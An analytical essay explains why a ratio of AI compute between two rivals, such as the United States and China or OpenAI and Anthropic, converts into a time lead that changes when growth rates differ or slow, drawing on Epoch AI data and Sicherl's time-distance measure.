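# Why Unequal or Slowing Compute Growth Changes the Time Lead That a Compute Ratio Represents

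## Compute ratios, growth rates and the case where the lead stays constant

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts often compare two companies or countries in AI by the ratio of their compute, such as a leader having ten times as much as a follower. Many then convert the ratio into a time lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for instance, equates a tenfold American advantage in total computing power with a lead of one to two years. The conversion depends on how fast compute is growing, and it gives a constant number of months only in one special case.

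The length of the lead in months matters because policy arguments depend on it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this argument and questions it, reporting that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

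Compute gets this attention, ahead of talent or data, partly because analysts can count it and partly because it has tracked performance well. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists three uses for companies' chips (training large models, serving customers, and testing new designs and methods) and notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that its early build-out of compute was a key advantage over Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes American export controls as an attempt to keep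 the largest possible lead in total computing power.

### Four ways to count compute

The installed stock is the capacity of all the chips in place on a given date. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second, in a low-precision 8-bit format, by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at more than 15 million H100e, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. Rated processing power is a rough guide to useful work, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

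A ratio of compute stocks also depends on whether compute is assigned to its owner or its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, a ratio of about fourteen to one. That count omits chips smuggled into China and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, which makes any American-to-Chinese ratio built on them an upper bound. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so they barely appear in a table of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts use separately.

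National totals can hide how much compute a single project has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five, but OpenAI's at only 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's at barely 1%.

Yearly additions, the chips that a side acquires in one year, can give a very different ratio from total capacity for the same two countries. IFP estimated a fivefold American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, then projected that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and no chips were smuggled. In that projection, American firms would make chips equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, the United States would receive three-quarters of them, and China would have only its own output, equivalent to 167,000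 B300s. If smugglers diverted 4% of the American chips to China, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12.

A third measure is the compute of one training run, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower with a small national stock of compute can still commit a large part of it to one run, which is why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls constrain a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs. The ratio between two countries' largest runs may therefore be much smaller than the ratio between their stocks.

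The fourth measure is spending. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for them. If American firms pay what Chinese firms would pay without sanctions, a fourfold gap in spending means a more than sixfold gap in computing power. Electrical capacity, another common stand-in, has a similar defect. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more work per watt.

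A calculation therefore cannot combine a ratio from one of these measures with a growth rate from another, and two ratios from different measures are not evidence of a trend.

### Growth factors, logarithms and two ways to compare curves

A growth factor, G, is the multiple by which compute grows in a year. With a growth factor of 3, a stock of 100,000 H100e becomes 300,000 after one year and 900,000 after two. The natural logarithm, written ln, turns this repeated multiplication into addition. Since ln 3 is about 1.10, each year of tripling adds 1.10 to the logarithm of the stock. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes ln 9 / ln 3 = 2.20 / 1.10 = 2 years, and a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.30 / 1.10 ≈ 2.1 years. The growth rate used in formulas is the logarithm of the growth factor, g = ln G.

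Epoch tested a growth factor against history by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At 4x growth a year, the GPT-4 run would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 5x about 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's separate estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵.

An analyst can compare two such curves, one for the leader and one for the follower, in two ways. The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's on the same date. The time lead is the time, in months or years, between the dates on which the two sides reached the same level of compute.

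A Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates both the compute ratio and the time lead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it held about 81,000 H100e in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that its capacity was then 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so R was about 14. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, Google had the world's largest site in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e, which is about the size of Horinger. The time lead at that level is therefore about 27 months.

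### The constant case

Suppose that the leader has compute L today, that the follower has L/R, and that both grow by the same factor G every year. T years ago the leader had L/Gᵀ. The time lead is the value of T at which the leader's past compute equals the follower's present compute:

L/Gᵀ = L/R, so Gᵀ = R, and therefore **T = ln R / ln G**.

T does not depend on the size of the leader's stock or on the date. A year later both sides have G times as much compute, so the ratio is still R and T is unchanged. The follower must multiply its compute by R to reach the leader's present level, which also takes ln R / ln G years at G-fold annual growth. The time since the leader had the follower's present compute therefore equals the time until the follower reaches the leader's present compute, though in general the two differ.

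*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a nine-to-one advantage in compute over China. If both countries' compute tripled every year, the US lead would stay at exactly two years. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) describes a note in which OpenAI compared its own 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. That is a ratio of 1.36, though the estimate comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison. Since OpenAI's capacity had been tripling, the ratio represents a lead of a little over three months.

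For a tenfold ratio the result depends heavily on G:

| Growth factor of both sides | Time for compute to double | Time lead for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 5 months | 17 months |
| 3x a year | 8 months | 25 months |
| 2x a year | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.5x a year | 21 months | 68 months |

A tenfold gap in compute is about 3.3 doublings. If compute doubles every five months, the follower needs under a year and a half to reach the leader's current level. If it doubles every 21 months, the follower needs more than five and a half years. Slower growth therefore lengthens the time lead, even though the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute in both cases. If nobody's compute grows at all, the follower never reaches the leader's level and the lead is infinite.

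Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute ratio with a lead of one to two years, which implies that compute grows by about 3.2x to 10x a year. Epoch's estimate of 5x a year for the largest language-model training runs since 2020 falls inside that range, but the tenfold figure refers to total computing power. The world's stock tripled in 2025, on Epoch's figures, which gives a lead of 25 months, slightly outside the one-to-two-year range. The error from using the growth rate of a different measure can be much greater when the ratio is larger. IFP's 31-to-1 ratio in yearly compute additions converts to 26 months at the 5x rate of training runs and to 45 months at 2.5x, the rate at which the world's additions have lately grown.

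### What the two conditions rule out

The first condition is that both sides grow at equal rates. This excludes a follower held back by export controls, as well as one catching up from a low base. Under equal rates, R stays the same, so the two sides' yearly additions must have the same ratio as their stocks. IFP's figures don't meet this condition. A stock ratio of five stays at five only if the leader adds five chips for each one the follower adds, but IFP projected 31, or 11 to 12 with smuggling. Some of the difference may arise because the stock figure covers AI supercomputers while the projection covers all AI chips. Carnegie gives a reason to expect unequal rates even without controls, because more chips lead to better products, whose revenue buys more chips.

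Horinger is an example of how the formula can fail when this condition isn't met. The record for the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year. At that rate, a ratio of 14 gives a lead of 27 months, which matches the lead taken directly from the record list because the leader's growth was close to steady over that period. But the formula doesn't predict how long Horinger will take to reach Colossus 2's present size. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028, a pace that would leave it far short of that size 27 months from now. However, one site's building plan is a poor proxy for a country's compute growth.

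The second condition is that the growth rates are steady. If both sides speed up or slow down equally, R stays the same but the number of months it represents changes. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. For a tenfold ratio, the formula gives 15 months at the first rate and 30 at the second. At 3x a year, a tenfold lead is 25 months, so growth must have been steady for the past 25 months for the backward reading to be right, and must stay steady for the next 25 for the forward one.

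Analysts rarely check either condition. They divide ln R by the growth rate, at the time of writing, of the frontier (the largest compute that exists at a given time). This shortcut conversion is exact when the lead stays constant, but otherwise it can be too high or too low. The size of the error depends on how the lead changes when the leader's and the follower's compute grow at different rates, and how it changes when growth slows.

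## Two ways to measure a lead in time

Unless the leader's and follower's compute grow at the same steady rate, the leader's time lead has two correct values. One is the number of months since the leader had the compute that the follower has now. The other is the number of months until the follower has the compute that the leader has now.

Write leader(t) and follower(t) for the two sides' compute at time t, counted by the same measure. The backward lead, B, is the number of years that satisfies

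**leader(t − B) = follower(t)**

and the forward lead, F, is the number of years that satisfies

**follower(t + F) = leader(t)**.

The 27 months between Google's record data centre of August 2024 and Horinger reaching about the same size are a backward lead. The matching forward lead, F, is the time Horinger will need to reach the present size of Colossus 2, and nobody can measure that yet. F is also how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped growing. If the leader keeps growing, overtaking it will take longer than F and may never happen, even if F is short.

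A chart of the natural logarithm of compute against time shows both leads. The vertical gap between the two curves today is ln R. The horizontal distance from the follower's current position back to the leader's curve is B years, and the distance from the leader's current position forward to the follower's curve is F years.

### What each lead depends on

Between t − B and t, the leader's compute rose from the follower's present level to the leader's own present level, which is a multiplication by R. In logarithms, the leader's growth over those B years must therefore add up to ln R. Over the next F years the follower will climb through the same range, so its growth over that period must add up to ln R as well:

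ln R(t) = ∫ g_leader(s) ds, from s = t − B to s = t

ln R(t) = ∫ g_follower(s) ds, from s = t to s = t + F

The integral sign ∫ stands for a running total. If growth rates change only once a year, it is ordinary addition.

B therefore depends on the ratio and the leader's past compute growth, while F depends on the ratio and the follower's future compute growth. An analyst with good enough records can look up B but has to forecast F.

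Suppose the leader had 100,000 H100e two years ago, tripled that to 300,000 over the following year, and then quadrupled it to reach 1.2 million today. The follower has 100,000 H100e today and will double its stock every year. The compute ratio is 12. The leader had the follower's current stock two years ago, so B is 24 months. The leader's logarithmic growth over those two years, ln 3 + ln 4 = 1.099 + 1.386 = 2.485, equals ln 12. The follower adds only ln 2 = 0.693 a year to the logarithm of its stock, so it needs 2.485 / 0.693 = 3.6 years, or 43 months, to reach 1.2 million.

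The shortcut conversion, which divides ln R by the frontier's current growth rate, gives a third number because the leader has just quadrupled its compute in a year.

| Measure | Growth it uses | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut conversion | Leader's current rate, 4x | ln 12 / ln 4 | 22 months |
| Backward lead, B | Leader's last two years, 3x then 4x | ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12 | 24 months |
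| Forward lead, F | Follower's coming years, 2x | ln 12 / ln 2 | 43 months |

If the leader had quadrupled first and tripled afterwards, it would still have gone from 100,000 to 1.2 million in two years. R, B and F would be the same, but the shortcut would give 27 months instead of 22, because it uses only the latest rate.

B equals ln R divided by the leader's average growth rate over the past B years, and F equals ln R divided by the follower's average growth rate over the next F years. The shortcut replaces both averages with the leader's growth rate on a single date. It gives B accurately if the leader's past growth was steady, but it gives F accurately only if the follower grows from now on as fast as the leader is growing today. The three numbers agree on every date only in the constant case, though they may coincide on some date by chance.

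An error in the estimate of the follower's compute also changes B and F by different amounts. This matters because the Federal Reserve, for example, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. If the follower in the example really had 200,000 H100e instead of 100,000, B would shrink by about eight months, the time the leader took to double from 100,000. F would shrink by twelve months, the follower's doubling time.

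### How each lead changes from year to year

The compute ratio rises when the leader's compute is growing faster than the follower's and falls when the leader's is growing more slowly. In symbols, ln R changes at the rate g_leader(t) − g_follower(t), with both growth rates taken on the same date. The change in each lead in time depends instead on growth rates from different dates.

For the backward lead, take the logarithm of both sides of leader(t − B) = follower(t) and differentiate with respect to time. With B′ for the yearly change in B, the left side changes at the rate g_leader(t − B) × (1 − B′) and the right side at g_follower(t). Rearranging gives

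**B′ = 1 − g_follower(t) / g_leader(t − B)**.

The follower now has as much compute as the leader had B years ago. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's did at that level, B stays the same. If it grows at half that rate, B increases by six months every year, and if it stops growing, B increases by a full year every year. In the example, the follower's compute is doubling each year, whereas the leader's tripled each year at the same level, so B′ = 1 − 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.37. A year from now the follower will have 200,000 H100e and B will have risen from 24 months to 28.

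This formula does not include the leader's present growth rate, so B will still be 28 months a year from now whether the leader's compute quadruples again or does not grow at all. An analyst who tracks only the backward lead will see no immediate effect from an acceleration at the frontier, even though the ratio changes at once.

The same steps applied to follower(t + F) = leader(t) give

**F′ = g_leader(t) / g_follower(t + F) − 1**.

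How fast F changes depends on the leader's current growth and on the follower's growth years from now, when it reaches the leader's present level. If the leader quadruples its compute over the coming year, a follower that is doubling every year when it reaches that level will need two more years to cover the extra factor of four. One year will have passed in the meantime, so F grows by one year, from 43 months to 55.

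### Today's forward lead is a future backward lead

On the date t + F the follower will have the compute that the leader has at t. Anyone who measures the backward lead on that date will find that the leader had this amount F years earlier. Hence

**F(t) = B(t + F)**.

In the example, the leader has 1.2 million H100e today, and the follower will reach that level in 43 months. The backward lead measured then will be 43 months, compared with 24 today. Nothing the leader does after today can change that later figure, because it depends on the leader's current level and how fast the follower reaches it.

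The identity also works in reverse. Today's backward lead is the forward lead of two years ago, when the leader had 100,000 H100e and the follower was 24 months away from that amount. Anyone who quotes it as the present lead is using an old figure, which is harmless if growth has been equal and steady since then and misleading otherwise. Forecasters can use the identity to check an estimate of F made in 2026 by measuring B on the day the follower reaches the leader's 2026 level.

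### Sicherl's time distance

The economist Pavle Sicherl has published on a general form of this measure since 1973. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, defined the S-distance between two units, such as countries, regions or groups of people, as the number of years between the dates on which they reach the same level of some indicator. He contrasted this horizontal comparison of two growth curves with the usual vertical one. His "ex-post" and "ex-ante" time distances are the backward and forward leads, respectively, defined by the same equations. Granger and Jeon (2003), in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models*, later applied the idea to evaluating forecasts.

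Sicherl treated the dependence on growth as his main result, concluding that time distance is "a decreasing function of the growth rate". For exponential growth, he divided the logarithm of the ratio by the leading unit's growth rate to get the ex-post distance, and by the lagging unit's future growth rate to get the ex-ante one. He also saw that this could confuse a political argument. If growth in both units rises from 3% to 5% a year, one interest group can correctly point to a widening absolute gap, another to an unchanged ratio and a third to a shrinking distance in time.

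A small percentage gap can be a long gap in time when the indicator grows slowly. *Gender Differences in Life Expectancy in the EU* (Sicherl, 2013) reports that women's life expectancy in the European Union in 2010 was 7.7% higher than men's, a difference of 5.9 years of life. Women had reached the men's 2010 level in 1983, a time distance of 27 years, because their life expectancy had taken about 4.6 years to rise by one year. For compute that triples every year, a 7.7% gap would be a lead of about 25 days.

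The 1987 paper has a similar contrast within one country. In 1971 the more developed regions of Yugoslavia had 2.44 times as many passenger cars per person as the less developed ones. Car ownership was growing by 21.7% a year, so Sicherl put the time distance at 4.1 years. The share of the population in the labour force was only 1.13 times as high, but it was growing by just 0.3% a year, so the time distance was 40.7 years. Both results are ln R divided by the growth rate, which assumes steady growth. That is a strong assumption for the labour-force figure, which reaches back to about 1930, before the Second World War and the creation of socialist Yugoslavia.

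His 1987 formulas let the two units grow at different rates but hold each rate constant, so the ratio and the time distance always rise or fall together. Once growth rates change, the two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in data Sicherl collected on the early internet. At the end of 1996, Finland had 8.8 times as many internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) per person as Slovenia. Sicherl (1999) calculated in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators* that Slovenia was 2.9 years behind. By August 1999 the ratio had fallen to 8.0, but the lag had grown to 4.8 years.

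The formula for B′ accounts for the change in the lag. Slovenia's host count was growing by about 21% a year in that period, whereas Finland's had doubled in a single year, 1994, when it passed through the same levels. That gives B′ = 1 − 0.19 / 0.72 = 0.73, which adds almost two years to the lag over two years and eight months. The ratio fell because Finland's growth had by then slowed even more than Slovenia's. Sicherl warned that the data may have exaggerated the Slovenian slowdown, but the divergence between the ratio and the lag does not depend on the slowdown's exact size.

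Finnish factory wages, another of Sicherl's examples, show how much the three conversions can differ. In 1981 men earned 1.31 times as much per hour as women, after adjusting for inflation. Men had last earned the women's 1981 wage in 1970, so the backward lead was 11 years, up from 7 years in 1976, although the ratio had fallen from 1.37. For the forward lead, Sicherl assumed that women's wages would keep growing at 1.3% a year and got 23 years. But his table gives 23 years as the distance at the average wage. For the men's wage, growth of 1.3% gives about 21 years, and the 1.0% that his growth table reports for the same period gives 27. The shortcut conversion, which divides ln 1.31 by the growth rate of men's wages, gives an unusable lead of roughly a thousand years, because men's real wages had risen by only about 0.1% in total over the previous five years.

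All of these definitions assume that the leader passed each level once. If the leader's series has fallen and recovered, it has been at the same level on several dates, and researchers have differed on which date to count from. Sicherl (2011), in *Comparing Transition Depression with the Earlier Depressions in Developed Countries*, counted from the first time an economy had reached a given output. *Measuring Central and Eastern Europe's Socio-Economic Development Using Time Lags* counts from the year after the benchmark country was last at or below the level. By that rule, Polish men's life expectancy in 2012 was 29 years behind Norway's.

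Compute seldom falls, but records such as the largest training run or the largest data centre rise in jumps, so the follower's present level often lies between two of the leader's records. The backward lag is then most naturally measured from the first date on which the leader had at least as much compute as the follower has now. If the leader's record jumped from 100,000 to 300,000 H100e overnight, a follower growing from 110,000 to 290,000 would be matched to that date the whole time, so its backward lag would lengthen by a month every month, however fast it grew.

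## When one side's compute grows faster than the other's

A compute ratio is a reading on one date, and it stays correct only if both sides grow equally fast. If the leader's compute grows steadily by the factor G_leader each year and the follower's by G_follower, the ratio after t years is

**R(t) = R(0) × (G_leader / G_follower)ᵗ**

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the leader's compute quadruples each year while the follower's doubles. The ratio doubles every year, to 20 after one year and 40 after two. By then, the original tenfold figure understates the gap by a factor of four.

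The leads in time grow differently. With steady growth, the averages that determine B and F are just the two sides' own growth rates:

**B = ln R / g_leader** and **F = ln R / g_follower**

In the example, B is ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months, and F is ln 10 / ln 2 = 3.32 years, or 40 months. Each year the ratio gains one doubling, which takes the leader six months and the follower twelve, so B lengthens by six months a year and F by twelve. In general, the yearly gains are

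**B′ = 1 − g_follower / g_leader** and **F′ = g_leader / g_follower − 1**

These are the earlier formulas for B′ and F′ without the dates, because steady rates are the same on every date. Neither formula contains R, so a twofold lead and a hundredfold lead lengthen by the same number of months a year if the growth rates are the same. The ratio grows by a constant factor each year, while each lead grows by a constant number of months.

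### Growth of Chinese and other training runs

Epoch AI has estimated how fast the compute used in single training runs has grown for AI models from China and for models from everywhere else, using its model database as of 7 January 2025.

The researchers counted a model as Chinese if at least one organisation behind it was headquartered in China. The other group covers the rest of the world, including the United States. From each group they took the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release, then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018. They excluded separately fine-tuned versions of existing models to avoid counting the same training compute twice. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The database had no compute figure for eleven models of particular interest, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers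 inferred one for each from benchmark scores. These estimates are speculative, but adding them did not noticeably change the result.

For each group, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time, allowing the line to bend or jump at most once. A single line fit the non-Chinese models, whose compute grew 4.8x a year. The Chinese line bent in October 2021, and compute grew 2.9x a year after that. At that rate, the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the other trend's January 2025 level.

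Those two years are the forward lead. A trend that grows 2.9x a year grows 2.9² = 8.4x in two years, so the compute ratio R was about 8.4. The backward lead was ln 8.4 / ln 4.8 = 2.13 / 1.57 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months. The ratio was growing 4.8 / 2.9 = 1.66x a year, so the forward lead was growing by ln 4.8 / ln 2.9 − 1 = 0.47 years (5.7 months) a year, and the backward lead by 3.9 months a year.

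| Date | Compute ratio | Backward lead | Forward lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 1.6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| January 2025 | 8.4 | 16 months | 24 months |
| January 2026 (extrapolated) | 14 | 20 months | 30 months |
| January 2027 (extrapolated) | 23 | 24 months | 35 months |

The shortcut conversion gives 16 months for January 2025, eight months less than the forward lead. If an analyst still used the ratio of 8.4 in January 2027, the shortcut would again give 16 months, but the same trends imply a backward lead of 24 months and a forward lead of 35 months.

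All these ratios and leads compare trend lines, so they may not match any particular pair of models. They also depend on the rounding of "about two years". If the true figure was from 21 to 27 months, R was between 6.4 and 11. A different R would raise or lower both leads in every row, but it would not change how fast they grow.

### How much the estimate depends on the fit

Giving a single pair of growth rates understates the uncertainty, because several lines fit the data about equally well. Epoch AI ranked the lines by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When two scores differed by less than 2, Epoch chose the line that better predicted data not used to fit it. If the lines were close on that test too, it chose the simplest.

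If the researchers had chosen the line with the lowest BIC for each group, the Chinese trend would have jumped in April 2021 and then grown by 3.5x a year. The other group's trend would have bent in December 2019 and then grown by 4.3x a year. These lines give a forward lead of about 18 months in January 2025 instead of 24, which implies a compute ratio of about 6.5.

One variant tracked only the largest model in each group at any time and gave growth rates of 3.1x and 4.2x a year since late 2021. Another let the trend line bend with fewer data points on either side, which lowered the non-Chinese rate to 4.4x. The table compares that rate with the Chinese rate of 2.9x.

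| Fit | Chinese growth | Other growth | Ratio grows by | Backward lead grows by | Forward lead grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x | 66% a year | 3.9 months a year | 5.7 months a year |
| Fewer points per segment | 2.9x | 4.4x | 52% a year | 3.4 months a year | 4.7 months a year |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 35% a year | 2.5 months a year | 3.2 months a year |
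| Lowest BIC | 3.5x | 4.3x | 23% a year | 1.7 months a year | 2.0 months a year |

The Chinese trend is slower in every row, so the direction of the drift seems fairly certain, but its speed does not. Over five years the forward lead would grow by 28 months on the preferred fit and by 10 months on the lowest-BIC fit. About two-thirds of the difference between those two fits comes from the Chinese growth rate, for which the data are also likely to be poorer. Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may be worse because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language sources, though it thinks the problem is limited at the frontier. A large Chinese run missing from the database would make the estimated Chinese growth rate too low if the run was recent and too high if it was early.

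Epoch AI's later estimate of 5x a year gives some support to the leader's growth rate, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 4x to 6x. If Chinese compute grows 2.9x a year, the forward lead would grow by 3.6 months a year at the low end of that interval and 8.2 months at the high end.

### Evidence since January 2025

No newer pair of growth rates appears to exist. Epoch AI's collection of work on the geopolitics of AI, which runs to November 2026, includes no update of the two trends. The 2.9x and 4.8x figures therefore describe the period up to January 2025, before most of the current construction of large data centres.

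Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) gave no new growth rates, but it reported that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, "though not dramatically so". The ratio would have risen by 88% in the fifteen months to April 2026 on the preferred fit, and by 29% on the lowest-BIC fit. The smaller rise is closer to that description, but the description includes no number, so it can't be used to choose between the fits.

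According to the same article, the best models are not always the ones with the most training compute, and Grok 3 and Grok 4, two very large American models, were probably inefficient for their size. A few such runs can steepen a trend without giving their developers a matching advantage. Epoch AI has too little data on companies' whole compute budgets to measure their trend, but it weakly guesses that the gap in total compute has not changed much. If that is right, the total-compute lead has stayed roughly constant, provided the common growth rate was steady, while the training-run lead has lengthened.

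Data on the installed stock suggest a somewhat different answer. One day before that article, Epoch AI reported that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had decreased over time. The share of the five largest American owners rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the Chinese share was still falling in 2025, when the world's stock tripled, Chinese-owned compute less than tripled that year. Both findings can be true, because the ownership figures omit smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

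An incomplete count distorts a compute ratio more than it distorts the drift. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute. If that share had been the same every year, China's true stock would always have been 1.5 times the recorded one, so the true ratio would be a third lower than the recorded ratio but would grow at the same rate. If smuggling had instead risen from nothing to a third of the total over two years, China's true growth would have been about 1.22 times its recorded growth in each year. Recorded growth of 2.5x a year would then have been true growth of about 3.1x. If the leader was growing 3x a year, the gap would have appeared to widen when it was slowly narrowing.

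Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. It is much less sure about the longer run. A lead in compute also does not translate month for month into a lead in measured performance. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

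### A follower that grows faster

A follower that grows faster than its leader first reaches the leader's present level, after F years, and later draws level with the leader itself. It draws level when the ratio has fallen to 1, after

**D = ln R / (g_follower − g_leader)** years.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, 1 million H100e against 100,000, and the leader's compute grows 2.5x a year while the follower's grows 5x. The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.4 years, but by then the leader has 3.7 million. The follower catches up after ln 10 / (ln 5 − ln 2.5) = ln 10 / ln 2 = 3.3 years, when both have about 21 million.

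In this example, the leader had the follower's present compute 30 months ago (the backward lead), but the follower will reach the leader's present compute in 17 months (the forward lead) because its compute is growing faster than the leader's did over the same range. As the follower catches up, the backward lead shrinks by 9.1 months a year and the forward lead by 5.2, and both reach zero when the two sides have equal compute. An analyst who looked only at the past would therefore overestimate how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level.

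If the follower grows more slowly, D is negative. On steady trends, the two sides were level at some date in the past and will not be level again. The follower still reaches every level the leader has reached, but with a growing delay. Measured capability shows a similar pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) projects that Chinese models will match the score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, by March 2027, but its fitted trend lines never cross because the American one is steeper.

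The formula for D also gives the growth rate a follower needs to catch up by a chosen date. On Epoch AI's preferred fit, Chinese training runs would have needed to grow by about 7.3x a year from January 2025 (4.8 times the fifth root of 8.4) to catch up in five years with a trend growing at 4.8x a year. Growth of 4.8x, though much faster than 2.9x, would only have kept the ratio at 8.4.

Among American companies, Anthropic has spent less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending has been growing faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.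 If OpenAI's spending grew steadily at that pace through the year, its annual rate in the third quarter was about $55 billion, a little under 1.4 times Anthropic's.

At those growth rates, Anthropic would reach OpenAI's third-quarter spending in less than three months and catch up with OpenAI in about 13 months. Projecting the same rates back to mid-2025 gives a ratio of about 1.9, which fits Epoch AI's judgement that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI that year.

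The 13-month estimate is sensitive to small changes in growth rates, because D divides by the difference between two similar rates. If Anthropic's spending grew 3.5x a year instead of 4x, it would take about 25 months to catch up with OpenAI, and at 4.5x it would take about nine. The time Anthropic needs to reach OpenAI's third-quarter level varies much less, from two and a half to just over three months across the three cases. D is also sensitive to errors in the ratio. If Anthropic paid 20% less than OpenAI for the same computing power, the ratio in computing power would be about 1.1, and at the same growth rates Anthropic would catch up in four months instead of 13.

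## How export controls slow the follower's compute growth

An export control can take away part of the follower's compute once, or it can slow the growth of that compute. A one-time loss adds a fixed number of months to the lead, while slower growth adds more months every year it lasts.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both grow 5x a year, so both leads are 17 months. If an export control halves the follower's compute overnight, the ratio rises to 20. The follower needs about 5 months to double its compute and get back to where it was, so both leads rise to 22 months and stay there. If the control instead cuts the follower's growth from 5x to 3x a year, the backward lead is still 17 months on the first day but grows by 3.8 months a year. After about 16 months, the growth cut has lengthened the backward lead by more than the halving did.

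| Effect of the control | Compute ratio | Backward lead | Forward lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 17 months | 17 months |
| Stock halved, at any later date | 20 | 22 months | 22 months |
| Growth cut to 3x, on the first day | 10 | 17 months | 25 months |
| Growth cut to 3x, after one year | 17 | 21 months | 31 months |
| Growth cut to 3x, after three years | 46 | 29 months | 42 months |

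The forward lead depends on the follower's future growth, so it jumps by eight months on the day the growth rate falls. The ratio and the backward lead do not change that day, so an analyst who measured only those would see no effect from the control.

### Limits on new chips reach the stock slowly

Export controls mostly limit the chips the follower can add, and leave it the chips it already has. Suppose the leader's compute stock is 1,000 and the follower's is 100, and both would normally grow 2.3x in a year, to 2,300 and 230. If a control halves the follower's additions, the follower gains 65 instead of 130 and ends the year with 165. The leader adds 1,300 that year, 20 times as much as the follower, but the ratio of their stocks rises only from 10 to about 14.

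If the control stays in place and both sides' additions keep growing 2.3x a year, the stock ratio reaches 17 after the second year and 18 after the third, then levels off at 20. The backward lead rises from 33 months to 38 in the first year, then more slowly towards 43. Permanently halving the follower's additions therefore causes a one-time loss spread over several years. The ratio rises without limit only if the follower's additions also grow more slowly than the leader's.

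IFP projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. If every later year were like 2026, the ratio of their installed compute would eventually settle at 31 to 1. The present lead in installed compute is much smaller.

### Finished chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

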